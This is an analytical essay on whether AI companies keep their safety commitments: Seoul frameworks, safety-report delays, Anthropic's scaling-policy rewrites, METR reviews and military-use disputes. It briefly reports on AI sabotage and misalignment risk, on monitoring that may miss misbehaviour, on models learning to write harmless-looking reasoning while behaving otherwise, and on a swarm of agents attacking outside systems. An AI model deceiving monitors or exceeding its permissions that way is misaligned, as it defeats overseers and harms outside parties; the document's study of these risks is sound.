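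A low score is also weak evidence that a company protects its model weights poorly, because the study measures disclosure. A company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves, and some signatories develop few models of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures, so other companies could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The 17% average is good evidence that the public knows little about how companies protect their weights.

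### Scores on safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined how much companies had promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would still score only 54%, so the standard, which SaferAI researchers helped design, is demanding. But 54% is also three times the median, so most companies could promise far more by copying their competitors.

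The study rates written frameworks, so a company's score doesn't show whether it follows its framework or how careful it is in practice. The study's most useful finding for judging compliance is that the frameworks are vague. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

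A simple count of broken promises would favour companies with vaguer frameworks. Suppose a company's framework says that it "may consider" a pause if a model poses a "severe" risk. If the company finds a worrying result, meets to discuss it and releases the model the next day, nobody outside could show that it had broken its promise. If another company had promised to pause at a specific test score and released a model that reached it, the breach would be obvious.

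### Frameworks that missed the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Ten of the 16 original signatories published a framework by about that date, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The six that did not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A missing framework matters less if a company is not building models near the frontier, but Mistral and Zhipu publish capable models that anyone can download.

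xAI met the deadline only in form. On the day the summit opened, it published a draft that applied to unspecified future models, and said it would release a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without any acknowledgement on the company's official channels. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, after it had already released its Grok 4 model.

Even so, the deadline had some effect. Several companies published their first framework in the two weeks before the summit. This suggests that a fixed date and a public event can get companies to produce a document, though not necessarily a good one, as Cohere's 8% shows.

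### Models released before their safety reports

Companies usually describe a model's safety tests in a report called a system card or model card. They promised in the White House commitments to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing. The commitments set no deadline, but a report published weeks after a release comes too late to help users or outside experts judge the model before people start relying on it.

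Companies handled six releases in 2025 very differently:

| Product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | none | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 22 May | none |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August | 7 August | none |

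Google said it considered the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and had already tested it for safety. But Google had called the model its most intelligent and soon let the public use it for free. Google's first report on the model gave little detail. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

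Google's explanation shows how a company can delay keeping a promise by labeling a model "experimental." If the company needs to publish a report only when the model leaves that stage, it can release the model to millions of people first and decide later when the stage ends.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no separate safety report because it was "not a frontier model". That is a reasonable reading of the White House pledge's original scope clause, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. OpenAI first released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, only to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the tool's safety report on the day it extended access to cheaper plans.

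xAI had not signed the White House pledge, but it had promised at Seoul to be open about how it managed risk. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said after the launch that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The company did not publish results until August.

A company may test a model on time and still publish the report late. The Google and xAI statements may therefore both be accurate, but nobody outside the companies could check them while the models were already on offer. The same-day reports for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 show that a company can finish its testing and report before a major launch.

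### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Many people understood this as a fifth of all the company's computing power, which would have been more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would be owed 20 units over the four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team's share that year would be 1%.

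OpenAI apparently did not deliver even this smaller amount while the team existed. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team the same month, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to a fifth.

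Altman replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. In August 2024 he restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", and said OpenAI had made this commitment in July 2023. But his version no longer limited the 20% to computing power secured by a particular date, which could make the total much larger. It also replaced research on controlling superhuman AI with safety work in general, which could include filters for an ordinary chatbot.

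The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it has time, but it would have to explain why the team it set up for the work was short of computing power in the first year. The evidence that it broke the original promise comes mainly from former staff and anonymous sources, though their accounts agree with each other. OpenAI could easily have answered them by publishing figures that would let anyone check whether it was keeping the promise, but it has not done so.

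### Promises kept when they cost something

Some companies have followed their frameworks when it was inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 the company could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so before releasing the model it tightened the security of the weights and added classifiers to block dangerous requests about such weapons. Anthropic did this without having established that the model crossed the threshold, though it could have spent longer arguing that it did not.

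X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, the company had to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

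Pausing "parts" of development may fall short of the halt that version described. OpenAI was also still planning a wide release, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #181*, and has since released Astra models to the public. The release would be consistent with the framework if OpenAI's new safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are. The case is still better evidence that the framework works than a published document alone would be, because OpenAI gave its own model an inconvenient rating and announced it.

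Companies also point to sacrifices they have made as proof that they take safety seriously. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy. Calvin listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including its enormous computing deals and a letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents that it later walked back. Amodei conceded that the company had made some mistakes but argued that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed them, citing its strict biological safeguards, its support for California's AI safety law and its clash with the Pentagon.

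Only some of the items in these two lists concern promises. Anthropic's biological safeguards fulfilled a commitment in its framework. But the company had not promised to support the California law, and Calvin did not claim that it had promised to avoid large computing deals. The lists are much more useful for judging Anthropic's priorities than for judging whether it keeps its promises.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

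An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal evidence can check claims that researchers conducting scoring studies have to take on trust. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done this most often at Anthropic, starting with a 2025 report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against its intentions. Anthropic published the report as practice for possible future obligations, with a review by METR.

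METR's later reviews have been critical. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 presented evidence mostly clearly but contained weak reasoning in several places. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic prepared changes to both reports, which METR also reviewed. The reviews therefore affected what the company told the public, even though METR could not require corrections.

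#### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which is the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In support, Anthropic claims that its models probably cannot hide dangerous abilities, that tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

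On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

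The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A model's weakness is reassuring only until the company trains a stronger one. A safety case based on reliable tests and monitoring might partly carry over to the next model, but on METR's reading, Anthropic would have to make much of its case again with better evidence.

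Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic did disclose some embarrassing lapses in the public report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several. In one, AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. In another, training had put pressure on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write something harmless without changing its behaviour. These admissions count in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the lapses.

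#### More access and more redactions

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices, and it acted quickly. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and that METR will publish its results. METR had agreed to its October review before the new arrangement, so that review did not benefit from it.

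METR's next review, on 5 November, drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

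The public could examine little of the evidence behind that opinion. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers can tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

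Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny. In February and March 2026, they joined Anthropic in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But Bengio (2026), who chairs the International AI Safety Report, found that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited and that no standard audit exists. A company can still largely choose who examines it, what they see and how much of the evidence they may publish.

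## Why do companies rewrite their commitments?

A company that finds a promise inconvenient can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Since 2024 several laboratories have loosened limits on what customers may do with their models or on how they develop the models themselves. They most often cited competition with other companies or with China.

### Limits on military use

OpenAI, Meta and Google each relaxed a limit on military use between January 2024 and February 2025.

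| Company and date | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" uses | No use of the service to harm people, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | The same text, with an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
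| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights |

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the list of uses its policy banned. Its changelog described the new policy as clearer and did not mention the military, so few people noticed until The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI then said the old ban seemed to rule out work it wanted to do, such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The new policy still banned weapons but allowed many other military uses that the old one had prohibited, such as an army office using ChatGPT to draft fuel orders.

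Meta kept the wording of its ban on military use but granted an exception. On 4 November 2024 it opened its downloadable Llama models to US national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama. Meta's terms prohibited this, but Meta had no way to stop it. The ban kept law-abiding American contractors from using Llama without restraining a foreign army, which is a fair reason to reconsider it.

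After the staff protest over Project Maven, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue. It went further than the other companies on 4 February 2025, when it deleted the list. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. An engineer who could once have objected that a project was a weapon and therefore forbidden would now have to argue that the human oversight was not "appropriate", and Google decides what is appropriate.

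The geopolitical reason is hard to separate from the commercial one, because a company that wants democracies to have the best military AI also earns money by supplying it. Google and OpenAI both signed Pentagon contracts in 2025. Customers and employees who had relied on the old rules had no say in the changes.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from deploying a model if its risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 version still required adequate safeguards for dangerous models, but added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

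OpenAI set four conditions for making an adjustment. It would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause makes the most sense for deliberate misuse. If a rival releases a model that gives anyone instructions for growing a dangerous virus, an attacker blocked by OpenAI's filters can use that model instead. The filters then prevent less harm but still block students and doctors.

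The same reasoning fails for accidents. If a rival's model might escape its developer's control, releasing a second model with the same fault adds to the danger, because either could cause a disaster. OpenAI's third condition should prevent this mistake, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition. Also, if every laboratory could lower its protections to just above those of the least careful one, they could all end up with protections nearly as weak.

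### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic made a larger change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with narrower ones.

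Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day, but there is no good evidence that the Pentagon caused the rewrite. The scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks and leaves customers' conduct to the usage policy, so changing it did nothing to satisfy Hegseth. The revision was also so thorough that Anthropic had probably been preparing it for some time.

#### Duties that became conditional

Anthropic's old policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

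If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

In the other scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong safety case. It must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.

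Anthropic has promised to wait if it is far ahead or if its competitors are also being careful. In the most worrying case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the policy requires no delay, even if Anthropic cannot show that its own model is safe.

Many protections also changed from duties into industry-wide recommendations. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects and better internal monitoring, but does not guarantee that it will meet this standard.

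Some of Anthropic's duties still apply whatever its rivals do. For example, it must keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they were.

#### Duties that Anthropic added

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments" under the policy, and report whether it meets them. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

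Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must also disclose how its safeguards compare with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

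These additions have had some effect, since METR could criticise the August Risk Report only because Anthropic had written it. But the new duties mostly require Anthropic to explain its decisions, whereas the old promise could have forced a decision. A high risk in a Risk Report does not by itself stop a release, because the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide how to respond.

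#### Anthropic's reasons

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the US government had moved slowly on AI safety, and no company could meet some of the later requirements on its own.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, as Anthropic found when it tested for biological weapons risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

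That is a good reason to improve the tests, or to act cautiously when their results are unclear, as Anthropic had done. But it does not explain why the duty to stop should depend on what competitors do.

The point about impossible requirements is stronger. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND research institute that found security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". If the old policy had eventually required such security, Anthropic would have had to stop indefinitely while others continued. Anthropic said it could have defined the later requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

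Executives were more direct in interviews with TIME. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between honoring it and keeping up with its rivals.

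Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's old promise was never as firm as it looked. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself. The new version is more honest about this, though people who trusted the old one had some reason to feel misled.

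#### Smaller amendments

Anthropic's public list of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes some less dramatic changes. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one made teams rush.

Anthropic's change in May 2025 deserves more suspicion. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model. The old wording exempted Anthropic only from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new wording exempted it from protecting against any sophisticated insider or anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, which is plausible. But the timing makes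 its decision to apply the standard to Claude Opus 4 somewhat less impressive.

Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its scaling policy four times between April and July 2026, and not all of the changes favoured the company. The amendments gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In the July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy does not require it. But Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

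Anthropic also twice redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the July wording, a model that speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress enough to cancel the effect. Anthropic still declared in November that it had met the threshold, although the rewording looks like a company raising the bar as its models approach it.

### Does stopping alone only help careless rivals?

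Supporters of conditional promises argue that one company's restraint does not remove the danger. If the most careful laboratory stops, the others still build the technology, and the careful one loses its influence over how they do it. It also loses access to the strongest models, which it needs for safety research.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), uses rough numbers to illustrate how stopping alone could make a good outcome less likely. In the example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance is 70% when it races and 60% when it stops.

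The calculation assumes that Anthropic's racing doesn't affect how carefully everyone works. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead on safety also encourages the others to race. Suppose this extra pressure lowers the two probabilities to 65% and 50%. Racing then gives 57.5%, and Anthropic would do better to stop and leave its rivals to work at a calmer pace. The numbers in both cases are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how much one laboratory speeds up the others.

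Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but writes that it also gives a company more power to move others toward good practice. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

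This evidence weakens the claim that unilateral restraint achieves nothing. But the practices that spread, such as publishing a framework or filtering questions about biological weapons, did not require a company to give up its competitive position, so they are only weak evidence that rivals would follow a company that stopped training.

Each laboratory also has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was already leading the race when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown might preserve that lead, while slowing down alone would reduce it. This does not refute Amodei's argument, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic alone decide whether it is correct.

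### What is a conditional promise worth?

Critics of conditional promises reply that these promises lapse when people most need them. A company hardly needs a promise to hold back a dangerous model when it would lose little by waiting. It has the most to lose when rivals are close, and Anthropic's policy removes the duty to delay in that situation unless all those rivals have strong safeguards.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the duty applied. That depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and thus on its private estimates of other companies' unreleased models. If Anthropic ended a delay because it thought a rival was catching up, outsiders could not easily prove it wrong.

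Conditional promises can still be useful if several companies make them. A company that fears losing its lead might accept a limit if it knows the others will accept it too. This requires each company to have good evidence of what the others are doing, and antitrust law may restrict how far they can agree on limits directly. No company will move first if they all wait for proof that the others have already become careful.

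Anthropic's new promise gives little protection in a close race, as critics say, but the old one may not have given more. Anthropic could amend the old promise, and its leaders have now said they would have seen no point in stopping alone. The main advantage of an unconditional promise that a company can withdraw at any time is that the withdrawal is public, which gives staff, customers and governments a chance to object.

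### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had acted alone after all and delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

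The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) conflates this pause, which keeps new models from the public, with the training delay, which postpones the next generation. Amodei also said Anthropic had limited internal use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

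As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

#### Did the policy require a delay?

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

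This probably met part of the condition for a required delay, since the policy covers highly capable models that Anthropic will soon develop. But Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close, and Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. There is also no strong evidence that all of Anthropic's competitors had contained the risk. In September, Amodei had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems.

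So the policy most likely did not require the delay, which Amodei presented as voluntary. Anthropic expected to reach one of its most important thresholds, and whether it waited depended on its leaders' judgment at the time, as critics of the February rewrite had reason to fear.

Those leaders did choose to wait, which counts against the strongest version of the competition argument. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the company's October filing with the stock market regulator to mean that any further slowdown had to cover the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic slowed down without its rivals. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that this was 11 days after its shares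 began trading, following a record $81 billion offering. New shareholders are unlikely to have demanded the delay.

#### How much time did it buy?

The training delay probably gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

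The six-week delay amounts to only a few days of lost progress because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving the methods for the next training run, so the run can start in January with a better design than it would have had in November. Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial" therefore seems generous. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic probably loses less progress than that.

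The 14-day waiting period could matter more, because it applies to each new frontier model and limits how quickly one model can help build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to impose, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

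The delay will have been worthwhile if better security prevents someone from stealing the next model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The release pause may also prevent some misuse, and it has a clearer cost, because Anthropic cannot sell general access to a model it holds back.

Outsiders still cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check more directly, if the company lets them see its training schedule and publish what they find.

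Anthropic will face a harder choice in January. Amodei has said that he will wait longer if the company's safety and security are not good enough, but he has not published a standard for judging them. If Google or OpenAI has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to judge its safety and security good enough.

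## Who should set the limits on government use of AI?

Anthropic's leaders will decide for themselves in January whether to keep waiting, and few people dispute that a company may hold back its own product. Limiting what a government does with a model it has bought is more controversial. Some people involved in the Pentagon dispute have argued that elected officials should set those limits, while others have argued for the developer, the legislature, or the developer until the legislature acts.

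### Elected officials and those who answer to them

The administration's case is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but cannot remove Dario Amodei. In April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Lawfare quotes Emil Michael as saying that no company would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

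The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, put the argument more carefully. AFPI's Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but argues that a supplier the military relies on cannot also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His colleague O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that once a supplier is so deeply involved, the government may treat uncertainty about its cooperation as a security concern.

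This argument would hold even if all of Anthropic's limits were wise, because it is about who sets them. If every supplier wrote its own limits, a general's options would depend on which company built the software.

But voters can punish only the misuse they hear about, and much of what the military does with AI is secret. Five months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Michael's appeal to Congress is also in tension with the Pentagon's conduct, because Hegseth wrote the "any lawful use" rule and the main limits on autonomous weapons are departmental policies that the Pentagon can change.

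The Contrarian's *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules* concludes that the administration does not want elected officials to write the rules and would prefer to have none. That goes too far, because Trump's June memorandum on national security AI contains some rules, although the executive branch wrote them for itself and can rewrite them.

### Developers

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions and that it may choose other contractors. He also claimed that a company may decide what to sell and that a developer knows where its product fails.

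Amodei expanded on this in a CBS interview on 27 February, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. The interviewer pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft because aircraft have been around for a long time, whereas AI is new, changes very quickly and has a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. He called Anthropic "a good judge of what our models can do reliably".

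Some employees of Anthropic's competitors agree. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Google and OpenAI employees who told the California court that today's best systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting".

A developer's knowledge of how its model fails is a good reason to let it limit uses in which the model might fail. That knowledge is much less relevant to mass surveillance, where the greater danger is that the model works well. Anthropic's engineers have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. They also cannot see how Claude performs on classified networks, though the Pentagon's testers can.

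A developer's limits may also be too weak. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups, which supported neither side in the California case, argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to check whether each target was lawful. The public evidence about Iran does not establish this. But a company that wants to keep a military customer has a reason to forbid only what the customer can easily do without. Amodei said Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted, and that to its knowledge nobody had yet run into the two restrictions.

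#### What the court briefs supported

The docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic in April, as the Washington court prepared to hear the full case. AFPI filed the only one for the government. The imbalance is poor evidence that developers should set the limits, because most of Anthropic's supporters objected to the punishment. Someone can think Anthropic should have signed the Pentagon's terms and still think the government broke the law by blacklisting it.

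In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations complained that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding. They predicted that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, defended Anthropic's right to speak about the limits of its technology but conceded that the government may refuse to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms.

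The briefs in California were similar. Former service secretaries and retired officers accused civilian leaders of using national security powers for "retribution". Microsoft wanted a pause and a negotiated settlement. A union of federal employees saw the measures as part of a wider campaign against the administration's perceived enemies. The Catholic theologians, unusually, endorsed the two restrictions themselves and described such boundaries as "caution, not defiance".

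### Legislatures

Rozenshtein (2026), who has supported Anthropic in court, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the company or the Pentagon. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, he writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. But he does not trust "all lawful purposes" as a limit either, because surveillance law is much older than AI that can monitor millions of people. A statute would bind whichever company replaced Anthropic and would remain in force under the next president. Congress already sets conditions on weapons and intelligence collection.

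As Hegseth's deadline approached, others made the same demand. A coalition of groups wrote in a letter that Americans should not depend on a private company as the "last line of defense" for their rights, and asked congressional committees to make Hegseth testify, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for "strong, binding" rules on AI in national security, according to Fortune (2026).

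The usual objection to having Congress set the limits is that it is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, adds that legislators cannot foresee all the design choices that affect how a government's AI behaves. Even a model that obeys every statute could exploit the gaps between them.

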